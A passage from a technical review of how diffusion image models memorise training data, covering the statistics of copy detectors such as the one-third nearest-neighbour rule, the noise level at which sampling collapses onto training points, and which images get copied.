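Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an example to defeat this remedy. Their true distribution consists of two interleaved half-circles in the plane, blurred with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and their training set has 2,000 points. The "model" is a mixture that, with probability ρ, picks one of 20 chosen training points and moves it by at most 0.02. Otherwise it draws a new point from the true distribution and moves it by up to 0.25, which pushes many samples away from the training data. The detector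 used λ = 20 and γ = 1/4,000, so a ball could contain at most half a training point on average. The table gives median p-values over ten runs. The older test's p-values are for the most suspicious region.

| Test | Perfect model | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Older test, 1 region | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
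| Older test, 5 regions | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Older test, 10 regions | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Older test, 20 regions | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The older test does even worse than the table suggests. With 20 regions, it reports the lowest of 20 p-values, which has a median of 0.034 for a perfect model, so the perfect model's 0.035 is not a false alarm. Correcting for this selection raises the 0.005 at ρ = 0.3 to about 0.1.

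The detector probably succeeded at ρ = 0.1 partly because it underestimated p(B). Each of the 20 points receives 0.5% of the model's samples, in a disc of radius 0.02. Along the middle of a half-circle, such a disc has a true probability of about 0.08%, so the excess is around 7, well short of λ = 20. But the detector extrapolated from balls with 400 training points, a fifth of the set. These balls have a radius of roughly 0.6, so they are much wider than the blurred curve, and most of their area is empty. Scaling down from them with k = 2 would give only about a quarter of the true probability, which is enough to lift the apparent excess above 20. The error did no harm in this test, because it would raise the perfect model's ratio only to about 4, but it would cause false alarms if λ were small enough.

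Looking at small scales also helps detect copying in images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested a sample in which 20% of the images were noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images and the rest were other photographs. A statistic that pooled all scales gave p = 0.08, while the small-scale version gave p = 0.005, the lowest value the test could produce.

### The one-third rule

Most experiments on diffusion models use a simpler criterion, which flags a generated sample as memorised if d₁ < d₂/3, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the sample to its nearest and second-nearest training points. The criterion comes from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon et al., 2023). *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the factor 1/3 as an empirical threshold that agrees with human perception. Papers were still using the criterion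 in late 2026, including *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026).

How often does the rule flag a perfect model? Suppose the density is roughly constant out to the second-nearest training point. Given d₂, exactly one training point lies inside the ball of radius d₂ around the sample, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The rule flags the sample if this point is in the concentric ball of radius d₂/3, which has (1/3)ᵏ of the volume. So

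probability of a false alarm = (1/3)ᵏ

This is 11% for k = 2, about 0.002% for k = 10 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for k = 20. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) bases the TwoNN estimator of k on the same law. The law does not depend on n, so taking more photographs of the mug would not lower the 11%.

The false alarm rates of other thresholds also depend on k. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) flags a sample when 1.82 · d₁ < d₂, which gives a false alarm rate of 30% for k = 2 and 0.25% for k = 10. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares the ratio of squared distances with a threshold c, so the rate is c^(k/2). Flagging 1% of a perfect model's samples requires a threshold on d₁/d₂ of 0.1 for k = 2 and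 0.79 for k = 20. Using a single threshold for all datasets therefore makes little statistical sense, even if it agrees well with human perception.

For photographs, false alarms from this source are negligible, so a high memorisation ratio is good evidence of copying. But the rule can miss most copies. Suppose k = 20 and a model spreads its samples evenly over balls around its training points, each with a radius of half the spacing. The model gives these balls a million times their true probability, but the rule flags only (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%, of its samples. A ratio of zero on photographs is therefore weak evidence against copying.

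Duplicates in the training set cause further misses. If an image appears twice, a generated copy of it has d₁ ≈ d₂ and goes undetected. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions* removes near-duplicates first for this reason. Repeated images can account for a lot of copying. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) matched samples from four CIFAR-10 models to training images, and three repeated images made up 37% to 60% of the matches.

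The formula for false alarms also assumes that the density is locally constant. This assumption matters most in the extreme tail of the distance ratio, which is the part the rule uses. Facco and colleagues tested their estimator on 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions. A few isolated points with very large ratios lowered the estimate of k to 6. After they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate was 22. A perfect model of such data would trigger the rule far more often than the formula's rate of (1/3)²⁰.

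Applying the rule to held-out real data is a safer way to measure its false alarm rate. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, plot distances for test images beside those for generated images as a baseline without memorisation. A related method compares each sample's distance to the training set with its distance to a held-out set, which should be the same size. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) warns that an 80/20 split makes even a good model look too close to its training data. By the spacing law, the typical distance to the larger set is then 4^(−1/k) times the distance to the smaller one, a factor of 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.93 for k = 20.

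Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, prove a general bound on the excess over such a baseline. They consider many models, each trained on its own dataset from the same distribution. The model information I is the mutual information, in nats, between a generated sample and the model that produced it. For any rule that flags samples as memorised, the average flagged fraction is at most √(I/2) above the fraction the rule would flag in samples pooled from all the models. The bound guarantees an excess of at most one percentage point only if I is at most 0.0002 nats. Because the baseline is the average model rather than the true distribution, the excess does not include errors that all the models share.

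Even with a good baseline, a count of close samples does not show how close the copies are to the training points or how many training points they come from. *The Null Is the Hard Part* copied 200 CIFAR-10 images with noise between 2% and 80% of the spacing, and the nearest-neighbour fraction was 1.0 every time. The fraction was also the same, 0.592, for a set with 100 images copied once each and a set with five images copied twenty times each. Ball mass distinguishes these cases. The radius at which the excess probability appears shows how close the copies are, and the size of the excess at each training point shows which points the model repeats.

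### Small, disjoint neighbourhoods

Some theoretical work assumes that a model's probability lies near its training points. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) examines why a diffusion model often fails to recover an image after running the deterministic sampler backwards to noise and then forwards again. It explains that the sampler has to stretch regions where the model has little probability, which magnifies small numerical errors. To prove that this becomes almost certain in high dimension, it assumes that each training point has a small neighbourhood to which the model gives substantial probability, and that no two neighbourhoods overlap. The proof keeps the number of training points fixed as the dimension D grows.

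This amounts to copying only if the neighbourhoods are small enough compared with the spacing. If the model gives each neighbourhood a probability of nearly 1/n, the ratio q/p there is about 1 divided by the expected count, so it is about 20 or more when the expected count is 1/20 or less. For balls, the radius must then be below 0.22 times the spacing when k = 2 and below 0.86 times the spacing when k = 20.

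Even a perfect model can have most of its probability in small, disjoint neighbourhoods of the training points, so disjointness alone does not imply copying. Suppose the manifold is divided into cells, each containing the points closest to one training point. With n training points, the average cell has a true probability of 1/n. If every cell shrinks slightly to leave a gap between neighbours, the cells are disjoint but still contain most of the perfect model's probability.

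Suppose a ball around each of the n training points reaches halfway to the nearest other training point, so that no two balls overlap. A ball that reached all the way would have an average true probability of 1/n. Halving the radius reduces this to about 2⁻ᵏ/n, where k is the intrinsic dimension, so the n balls together hold about 2⁻ᵏ of the true probability. A model that puts 90% of its probability in these balls gives them about 3.6 times their true probability for k = 2 and more than 900,000 times for k = 20.

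*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* makes a stronger assumption than disjointness, that each neighbourhood fits in a hypercube with sides much shorter than the pixel range. It also assumes that the true distribution has positive density throughout pixel space, so that k = D. If that density were uniform, a hypercube with sides half the pixel range would have a true probability of about 10⁻⁹²⁵ for D = 3,072. Under these assumptions, the model copies at any λ one might choose. On a low-dimensional manifold, the same hypercube could hold far more of the true distribution, and whether the model copies would again depend on the spacing.

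The experiments in that work support sparsity, which both explanations predict, but they don't test whether the probability is concentrated around training points. Reconstruction errors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 were larger where the sampler was more sensitive to its starting noise, and the work takes this sensitivity as a sign that the model generalises poorly. But a model that had spread its probability perfectly along a 35-dimensional manifold would also leave almost all of a 3,072-dimensional space empty, and its sampler would have to stretch the starting noise in the same way.

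### Copies that are far away in pixels

All these measures can miss a copy that the model has transformed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images. Anyone would recognise the results, but they are far from the originals in pixel distance, so the balls around the training points stay nearly empty and the copy rate is zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues restrict their definition to models intended to match p itself.

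The usual response is to measure distance between features, the internal activations of a network trained to recognise images. *Smoothing the Score Function* switched to features after the distance ratio in pixel space failed to distinguish between its CIFAR-10 models. The definition still applies, because a ball in feature space is still a set of images with a probability under p and under q. Crude features put unrelated images in the same ball, but this raises p(B) along with q(B). Comparing the two therefore guards against false alarms, which a fixed distance threshold does not do. The comparison can't detect copies that the features place far from their originals.

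*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour tests need a meaningful distance, which is hard to find in high dimension. It proposes a score for how much the model's density at a training point depends on having that point in the training set. This avoids choosing a radius, but it requires a model whose density one can estimate. The score would still miss a filtered copy, because such a copy adds nothing to the density at the original.

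A more direct remedy is to replace the ball with a set that also contains the transformed versions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes something similar in language models, which can concentrate probability on many near-verbatim variants of one training text, differing perhaps only in punctuation. For images, one could compare q and p on the set of all recoloured versions of x. However, this requires listing the transformations in advance, and the power law for balls no longer gives the true probability of the set.

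## The noise level at which sampling commits to one training point

A sampler that follows the empirical score ends on a training point, but at high noise it behaves much as it would with the true score. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used methods from the physics of glasses to calculate the noise level at which this similarity ends. They use the variance-preserving convention, and the formulas below convert their results.

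A sampler that follows the empirical score and adds fresh noise at each step reverses the process that noises the training set, so the weight wᵢ(x, t) is the probability that a sampler now at x will end at xᵢ. The sampler has committed to a training point once that point's weight is close to 1. Mirafzali and Marinescu simulate this with six training points on a line. They record when the weight of the training point where each trajectory ends first exceeds 0.95, and take the median over sixteen trajectories.

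### Shells of noise

Adding noise √t · z to a training point x₁ moves it by a distance whose square is t times the sum of D squared standard normal numbers. The squared distance has mean tD and standard deviation t√(2D), so the distance itself is close to √(tD), with a standard deviation of only about √(t/2) however large D is. For D = 3,072 and t = 1, the distance is about 55.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the probability that it falls at least 10% short of 55.4 is below one in ten trillion. The density of the noise is highest at x₁, but there is so little volume nearby that almost all the probability lies in a thin shell around x₁.

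Two shells can cross while sharing almost none of their volume. In high dimension, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. If another training point is at distance L from x₁, its squared distance from the noisy point is therefore about L² + tD, which puts the noisy point outside the other shell. The exceptions are training points that happen to lie in the direction of the noise. With enough training points, some always do, and a typical point on one shell also lies on many others. Copying begins when this overlap ends, because each noisy point then lies on only one shell.

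### One weight against all the others

Suppose that each of the D coordinates of the data is normal with mean 0 and variance s². (Biroli and colleagues use two such clusters, but the second is too far away to affect the result.) Let x = x₁ + √t · z. Before normalisation, the weight of the starting point x₁ is

exp(−‖x − x₁‖²/2t) = exp(−‖z‖²/2) ≈ e^(−D/2)

For any other training point, the average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2t) over the possible positions of xᵢ is a product of D one-dimensional Gaussian integrals:

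(1 + s²/t)^(−D/2) · exp(−‖x‖²/(2(s² + t)))

Since ‖x‖² is close to D(s² + t), the second factor is also about e^(−D/2), and it cancels when the two weights are compared. With n training points,

weight of all the others / weight of x₁ ≈ n · (1 + s²/t)^(−D/2)

At high noise this ratio is large, and x₁ is one candidate among many. It falls to 1 when

t = s² / (n^(2/D) − 1)

Below this value x₁ outweighs all the others together, and the sampler returns to it.

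### The random energy model

This calculation replaced a sum over n actual points with n times an average, which is risky when the terms are exponentials. Very large terms can dominate the average even if they are so rare that none occur among the n points.

The same problem arises in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced as a simple model of glass. In the original version, a system has 2ᴺ states with independent random energies, and the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). At high temperature, an exponentially large number of states share the probability. Below a critical temperature, a few states with the lowest energies have nearly all of it, which physicists call condensation. In the diffusion model, the states are the other training points, the energy of xᵢ is ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2t, and the temperature is 1. Lowering the noise increases the differences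 in energy, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Biroli and colleagues find which distances matter most. The largest contribution to the average comes from training points at a squared distance of about tD from x, which is also the squared distance to x₁. These are the points whose shells pass through x. Their expected number, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, is

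n · (1 + s²/t)^(−D/2)

which is the ratio of weights found above. While this number is large, such points exist and the average is accurate. Once it drops below 1, a typical training set has none. The nearest of the other points is then farther from x than x₁ is, and the sum over the others condenses onto a few points that x₁ outweighs. (The supplement to the work prints the two cases of this result the wrong way round; the main text has them right.)

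The two distances also match for other data. Given only x, the true starting example has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the clean examples that could have led to x, weighted by their probabilities given x, so both are typically the same distance from x. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025) use this in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis* to show that the starting point begins to outweigh the others at the same noise level at which the sum over the others condenses.

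### The entropy criterion

For data that are not Gaussian, Biroli and colleagues compare volumes. If a distribution has entropy H (the average of minus its log-density), its samples typically fall in a region of volume about e^H. For Gaussian noise of variance t this volume is (2πet)^(D/2), so n separate lumps of noise fill n times as much. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) describes collapse as the point where the volume of the true noised distribution matches the volume that n separate lumps need:

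H(pₜ) = ln n + (D/2) · ln(2πet)

Above this noise level, the lumps of probability around the training points overlap because their total volume exceeds that of the region containing them, while below it they are too small to fill the region.

Moving the last term to the left gives the entropy of the noisy data minus the entropy of the noise. This difference is the mutual information between a clean example and its noisy version, or how much the noisy version reveals about the clean one. Collapse begins when the mutual information equals ln n, the information needed to pick out one of n examples. For n = 50,000, ln n is 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same criterion for data made of discrete symbols, and *An exact information theory* extends it to models that have access to only part of an image.

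Each independent normal direction with variance s² contributes ½ ln(1 + s²/t) to the information. With D such directions, the criterion gives the same collapse variance as the sum over weights. Solving for n gives the number of training points needed to delay collapse until the noise variance is t:

n = (1 + s²/t)^(D/2)

The number of training points needed to delay collapse to a given noise level grows exponentially with D. For data with no structure in 3,072 dimensions, delaying collapse until the noise is only as strong as the data (t = s²) would take 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶², training points. With 50,000 points, the sampler commits to one of them when the noise is still 11.9 times as strong as the data. In the example with two clusters, it commits to a cluster even earlier, at a noise standard deviation of about √D, or 55, if the cluster centres lie one unit either side of their midpoint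 in every coordinate.

### Data on a manifold

Now suppose that the data vary in only k of the D directions, with variance s² in each, and are constant in the rest. The noise still acts in all D directions. But in the D − k directions off the manifold, all the training points have the same coordinates, so the noise there multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels. The ratio of weights becomes n · (1 + s²/t)^(−k/2), and collapse occurs at

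t = s² / (n^(2/k) − 1)

The formula no longer contains the ambient dimension. Achilli and colleagues derive this result with data scaled so that s² is D/k times their variance parameter. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) derives it independently in the variance-preserving convention.

The table gives noise standard deviations for s = 1 and n = 50,000. The "onset" column gives the noise level at which training points begin to attract, which the next subsection explains.

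| k | Onset | Collapse | Training points needed to delay collapse until the noise is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 10²⁰ |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 10³⁰ |
| 3,072 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 10³⁰⁷⁹ |

A low intrinsic dimension helps a great deal compared with k = 3,072, but the empirical score is still not usable at k = 30. At that dimension, collapse happens when the noise is almost as strong as the data, so stopping before collapse leaves a sample that is half noise. Ten times as many training points would lower the collapse level only from 0.97 to 0.85. Achilli and colleagues also find that bringing t down to a small fraction ε of s² before collapse requires ε^(−k/2) training points, which is 10ᵏ for ε = 0.01.

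When n^(2/k) is much larger than 1, the −1 in the formula hardly matters and

t ≈ s² · n^(−2/k)

Achilli and colleagues include an extra factor of ½ here in the main text of their first version, but it does not follow from their exact formula and is missing from their appendix. Achilli's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Statistical Physics of Generative Diffusion*, repeats the ½ directly below the exact formula. The ½ may come from the variance-preserving convention, where the noise variance at a small time is twice the time, so a formula for the time does need it. It is wrong in a formula for the variance, and it makes the collapse standard deviation too small by a factor of 1.4.

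Along the manifold, the noise has a typical length of √(kt). For small t, a ball of that radius around a typical point has probability of about (t/s²)^(k/2) under the true distribution, apart from a factor of √(πk). The approximation therefore implies that, at collapse, the ball is expected to contain about one training point, and the noise along the manifold is about as long as the spacing between training points. Neglecting the factor of √(πk) changes the radius by 19% for k = 10 and 8% for k = 30. For k = 10, the approximation gives a collapse level of 0.34 instead of 0.36. For k = 30, it gives 0.70 instead of 0.97, because a ball that size is no longer small compared with the spread of the data.

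Real data vary more in some directions than in others. If direction i has variance sᵢ², the entropy criterion becomes

Σᵢ ½ ln(1 + sᵢ²/t) = ln n

Faint directions can matter if there are many of them. With n = 50,000 and ten directions of standard deviation 1, the collapse level is 0.36. Adding a thousand directions of standard deviation 0.1 raises it to 0.87. At that noise level no single faint direction is visible, but together they supply more than half of the information that identifies the training point. An estimate of k that leaves out faint detail would therefore put collapse too late in sampling.

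Curvature seems to matter less. Achilli and colleagues bend a flat manifold by applying tanh to every coordinate, and find that the collapse level depends on (ln n)/k much as it does for the flat manifold. George and colleagues compute collapse times for tanh and two other functions.

These formulas describe a limit in which k goes to infinity and n grows exponentially with k. Collapse happens at a sharp threshold only in that limit. The squared length of the noise along the manifold varies by 45% for k = 10, 26% for k = 30 and 2.6% for k = 3,072. At k = 10, samplers will therefore commit over a broad range of noise levels around 0.36. For the mug, with k = 2, the formula is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

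### Attraction before collapse

Training points begin to attract before typical samples feel it. Achilli and colleagues calculate this by placing the sampler exactly on a training point x₁ while the noise level is still t. The weight of x₁ before normalisation is then 1, since its distance is zero. It equals the combined weight of the others when

ln(1 + s²/t) + s²/(s² + t) = (2/k) · ln n

They call the solution the onset time. For small t, the onset variance is e ≈ 2.72 times the collapse variance, so the onset standard deviation is about 1.65 times the collapse standard deviation. This agrees with their finding that the ratio of the two variances levels off when k is a very small fraction of D.

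Between onset and collapse, each training point has a basin of attraction, a region in which its weight exceeds that of all the others together. A sampler inside it will more likely than not end at that training point. To find the size of the basin, Achilli and colleagues repeat the calculation with the sampler displaced from x₁ by random noise of variance R. The two weights are equal when

R = t · (1 + t/s²) · [ln(1 + s²/t) + s²/(s² + t) − (2/k) · ln n]

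R is zero at onset and equals t at collapse. For example, with k = 10, n = 50,000 and s = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 lies between onset and collapse. At that noise level, the basin reaches a distance √(kR) of 0.88 along the manifold, but a typical noisy version of x₁ is 1.58 away, and only about 2% of noisy versions fall inside. As the noise decreases further, the noisy versions move closer to x₁, and at collapse a typical one crosses into the basin.

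### Where the fit is best

Achilli and colleagues find that p̂ₜ always fits the true distribution p best at a noise level reached after collapse, so stopping the sampler just before collapse does not give the best fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over draws from p of the log-ratio of the two densities. This divergence is infinite here because p has all its probability on a surface with no volume, so they minimise only the part that depends on t. They note that earlier work on kernel density estimates in high dimension found that the best bandwidth also lies past the collapse point.

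A short calculation shows why. Let x be a fresh example from p and d its distance to the nearest training point. At low noise, that training point dominates the density at x, so

ln p̂ₜ(x) ≈ −ln n − (D/2) · ln(2πt) − d²/2t

This is largest at t = d²/D, when the shell around the nearest training point just reaches x. For an average over many fresh examples, d² becomes its mean. When the noise is small, d² is about k times the collapse variance, so the best stopping variance is about k/D times the collapse variance. For k = 10, n = 50,000 and D = 3,072, the best noise standard deviation is about 0.02, far below the collapse level of 0.36. This explains why Achilli and colleagues find that, as k/D shrinks, the best stopping point approaches zero noise faster than the collapse point does.

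They describe the result as generalising while collapsing, but samples at the best stopping point are still copies of training points. Noise of 0.02 moves a sample only about 0.06 from its training point along the manifold, less than a tenth of the spacing between training points. Removing the noise in the other 3,062 directions would leave a near-copy of that point. The divergence is lowest at this noise level because more noise worsens the fit in every direction off the manifold, and there are far more directions off the manifold than along it.

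Achilli and colleagues also argue that the fit becomes perfect as k/D goes to zero. But they measure fit by the divergence divided by D, which would go to zero even with an error of several nats for each of the k manifold directions. The best fit available from the empirical score can therefore be poor.

### Proofs and tests

Parts of this theory are rigorous. Mathematicians have solved the random energy model, and Achilli's thesis gives a proof for Gaussian energies. For Gaussian data with equal variances, half of the collapse result follows from Markov's inequality alone, which implies that a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. Below the collapse level, the average weight of the other points is exponentially smaller than the weight of the starting point, so the starting point almost always outweighs them. Proving that the others outweigh it above that level is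 harder.

The general results have weaker support. Biroli and colleagues say their entropy criterion is "at the level of rigor of theoretical physics". For curved manifolds, Achilli and colleagues use the replica method, a physics technique that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. George and colleagues use a proved formula for the mutual information, but still call for a rigorous treatment of the whole argument.

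Biroli and colleagues tested the theory first on Gaussian mixtures with 20,000 training points, where the measured entropies agreed well with the formula in several dimensions. They then trained networks on 2,000 small ImageNet pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, and on 200 pictures of churches and conference rooms from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. They measured collapse in two ways:

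- They ran the sampler to a given noise level, duplicated the partly denoised image, and let the two copies continue with independent noise. Below the collapse level, both should end at the same training image.
- They recorded the last moment at which the identity of the nearest training image changed, averaged over 4,000 samples for LSUN.

The two measurements agreed with each other and the entropy criterion. This agreement is good evidence that these networks had learned something close to the empirical score, but it does not test the formula's dependence on dimension. Biroli and colleagues had to estimate the entropy from the training images, so the quantity they tracked, ln n minus the estimated information, is exactly the average uncertainty about which training image a noisy image came from. That uncertainty falls to zero when noisy images identify their originals, whatever the intrinsic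 dimension of the data.

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes the exact empirical score. Biroli and colleagues kept their training sets small because a network given more images could not reproduce the sharp changes in that score at low noise. When they trained on 40,000 LSUN images instead of 200, the network generated new images. The larger training set cannot explain this by itself, because if k were 35, the collapse level would fall only from 1.7 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the data. The network's score must therefore have differed from the empirical one.

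## Which training points are copied

A network can copy some of its training images and generalise around the rest. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) gave an early measure of this copying on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of the dataset, generated about a million images and found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. They also trained a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator with a different training method, and it copied 361 images. The two sets had 244 images in common, whereas chance would have produced about 10, so something about the images themselves must make them easier to copy.

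Pixel distance alone did not identify the copies. Nearly all the generated images very close to a training image showed blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image (the root-mean-square difference in pixel values, as a fraction of the pixel range), but it lay in a crowded part of the data, where many other training images of skies were about as close. A genuine copy was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

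The collapse formula gives one noise level for a whole dataset, so it does not distinguish these two cases. Merger and Goldt derive a criterion that applies to each point individually.

### A threshold for each point

A simplified kernel density estimate replaces the Gaussian bump around each training point with a ball of radius r, and spreads that point's share of the probability, 1/n, evenly over the ball. The estimate at x is proportional to the number of training points in B, the ball of radius r around x. If p(B) is the probability that a training point falls in B, the estimate is zero with probability (1 − p(B))ⁿ, or about exp(−n · p(B)), because that is the chance that B contains none of the n points. This chance is about 5% when the expected count n · p(B) is 3, and about 95% when it is 0.05.

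Merger and Goldt turn this gradual change into a sharp one by letting the dimension D go to infinity. The number of training points grows as n = e^(αD), and the ball mass shrinks as p(B) = e^(−βD), where the rate β depends on x. The expected number of training points in the ball is then e^((α−β)D). If β < α, the ball contains exponentially many training points, and the estimate approaches the true average density over the ball. If β > α, the ball is almost certainly empty. So x is in the copying region when the expected count in its ball is below 1, and one model can have both copying and non-copying regions.

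López Amado and colleagues use a similar criterion with Gaussian bumps. If a training point x occurs m times, its copies outweigh all the other training points at x as long as

Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2t) < m

where t is the noise variance and the sum runs over the other training points. The sum is a soft count of neighbours, in which a point much closer than √t counts for nearly 1 and a point much farther away for nearly 0. For m = 1 this is the onset condition of the global theory, evaluated at one training point instead of a typical one. López Amado and colleagues call it a heuristic, but for images they had planted in CIFAR-10 it gave the noise level at which the empirical score lets go of an image with an error of only 7% to 10%.

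### From an empty ball to a copy

The model generates nothing where its density estimate is zero, but that alone is not copying. Copies appear around training points, and a ball centred on a training point always contains that point, so the argument must consider the other n − 1 points. If their expected count in the ball is below 1, the training point is probably alone there. It gives the ball an estimated probability of 1/n, which is more than the true probability, although the excess is only twofold when the expected count is 1.

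This argument assumes that the model gives an isolated training point its full share of 1/n. Merger and Goldt themselves say that samples in a sparse region must be copies if the model puts any probability there, but López Amado and colleagues found that trained networks often put very little there. They trained models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a few planted images, each included between 1 and 32 times. The planted images ranged from more CIFAR-10 images to coloured handwritten digits. To test whether a model had stored an image, they applied a single denoising step to it at different noise levels and found the highest level at which the result stayed close to the original. They counted the image as stored if this level was above the 95th percentile for similar images that the model had not seen. Of the 12 coloured digits that appeared only once in training, 8 passed this test. Yet the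 models generated images that appeared up to four times in training at most 0.25 times per 100,000 samples on average. A model that generated images in proportion to their share of the training set would have produced an image with four copies about 35 times.

A model can therefore store an outlier but almost never generate it. This is probably because the network follows the empirical score near the outlier at low noise but not at high noise, when sampling trajectories would have to turn towards it.

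A more serious problem is that the choice of bandwidth determines which points count as copied. By the power law for ball mass, the expected count is (r/spacing)ᵏ, which is below 1 exactly when the radius r is smaller than the local spacing. As r grows, the copying region goes from containing every point to containing none. Merger and Goldt set the bandwidth to 1, in units where the hard sphere has a volume of about 1 and therefore a radius of 0.24√D. (They give the radius as 2πe, but the volume of a sphere with that fixed radius vanishes as D grows.) If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ball contains every image that differs from x by up to 0.24 on the scale used for the skies, which is far too wide a definition of a copy.

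In a sampler that follows the empirical score, the bandwidth is the noise level. As it falls to zero, every training point crosses the threshold, so no region generalises. Some regions can generalise only if the network stops following the empirical score at some noise level. The local theory does not predict that level, but it does predict that, among points with the same k, those in sparser regions cross first. The differences in noise level are small. With k = 35, a point where the density is a thousand times lower crosses at a noise level only 1.2 times higher.

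A model can also cross the threshold without producing anything that looks like a copy. Suppose k = 35 and the model spreads each training point's share of the probability along the manifold to 0.9 times the spacing. The expected count is 0.025 and the excess is about 40, so the definition with λ = 20 counts the samples as copies. But the one-third rule would almost never flag them, because almost all of them lie about 0.9 times the spacing from their training point.

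### Sparse images and crowded ones

Merger and Goldt tested the predicted order by training U-Nets, the standard convolutional networks for diffusion, on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They measured the sparsity around each training image as its mean squared distance to its 10 nearest neighbours in the training set. They then generated 4,000 samples from each model, assigned each to its nearest training image, and compared the sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images, d₁ and d₂.

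Generated samples near training images in sparse regions had larger ratios d₂/d₁ and met the one-third rule more often. Samples from the same model in crowded regions lay between several training images. The ratio hardly changed with sparsity for the held-out baseline images, so isolation alone does not explain the trend. The trend for generated samples also held at thresholds other than one third, and with sparsity measured over 5, 20 or 50 neighbours.

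Models with larger training sets copied less, and their copying depended less on sparsity, as the theory predicts. This comparison is less convincing because fewer repetitions of each image could also explain the decrease in copying. Every model was trained for a million steps on batches of 100 images, so each image was used 100,000 times in a training set of 1,000 and 10,000 times in a training set of 10,000. The comparison between images within one model does not have this problem.

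Whole classes followed the same pattern:

- In CIFAR-10, airplanes and ships lie in denser regions than trucks and automobiles, probably because so many of them have a plain blue background. The models copied trucks and automobiles more.
- In CelebA, portraits with hats vary more than portraits without, and the model copied them more.
- In an equal mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the digits lie closer together, and the model copied them less.

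The hats example combines the effects of how much the portraits vary and how rare they are. In Merger and Goldt's infinite limit, a class's share of the data makes no difference, because a constant factor is negligible beside an exponential one, but in a real dataset it matters. Only about 5% of the portraits have hats, so even if they varied no more than the others, the expected count in a ball among them would be about a twentieth as large as in a ball among the others.

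In these experiments, copying rises gradually with sparsity instead of jumping at a threshold. Merger and Goldt did not estimate where the threshold should be, but they suspect that the finite dimension blurs it. The formula for an empty ball suggests that finite dimension is only part of the explanation. With k = 2, the chance of an empty ball rises from 5% to 95% as the local spacing grows by a factor of 7.6, but with k = 35 an increase of 12% is enough. Distances between neighbouring photographs vary much more than that, as the skies show, so a single threshold should still look steep. The rise may also be gradual because a trained network probably has no single bandwidth, and because the distance to 10 neighbours is only a rough substitute for ball mass.

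### When common images come first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules are more common than others, and recorded when each training string first appeared among 100,000 samples. Strings built with common rules appeared earlier. Coincidence cannot explain this, because the grammar allows 6.4 billion strings, so a perfect model would hardly ever produce a given one. The effect disappeared when only the rule at the top of the grammar varied in frequency. A model trained on 10,000 CelebA images also copied portraits with common combinations of attributes earlier.

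The two results can both be right because they measure different things. The time of first appearance depends on how often the sampler visits a region, while Merger and Goldt's rate is the fraction of copies among the samples that land near a given training image. A model that rarely generates hats will take longer to copy its first hat, even if a larger share of its hats are copies. Merger and Goldt also report fewer copies in total for rare attributes. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models overproduce common features just before copying begins, which would make the first copies of common images appear earlier.

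Their measures of rarity also differ. A portrait with common attributes can lie in a sparse region by pixel distance if its background is unusual. A direct test would have to record each training point's sparsity, time of first copy and rate of copying in the same model.

### Duplicates

An image that appears m times in the training set has a stored probability of m/n instead of 1/n. If the model reproduces this, the excess in a small ball around the image becomes

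q(B)/p(B) ≈ 1 + m/(n · p(B))

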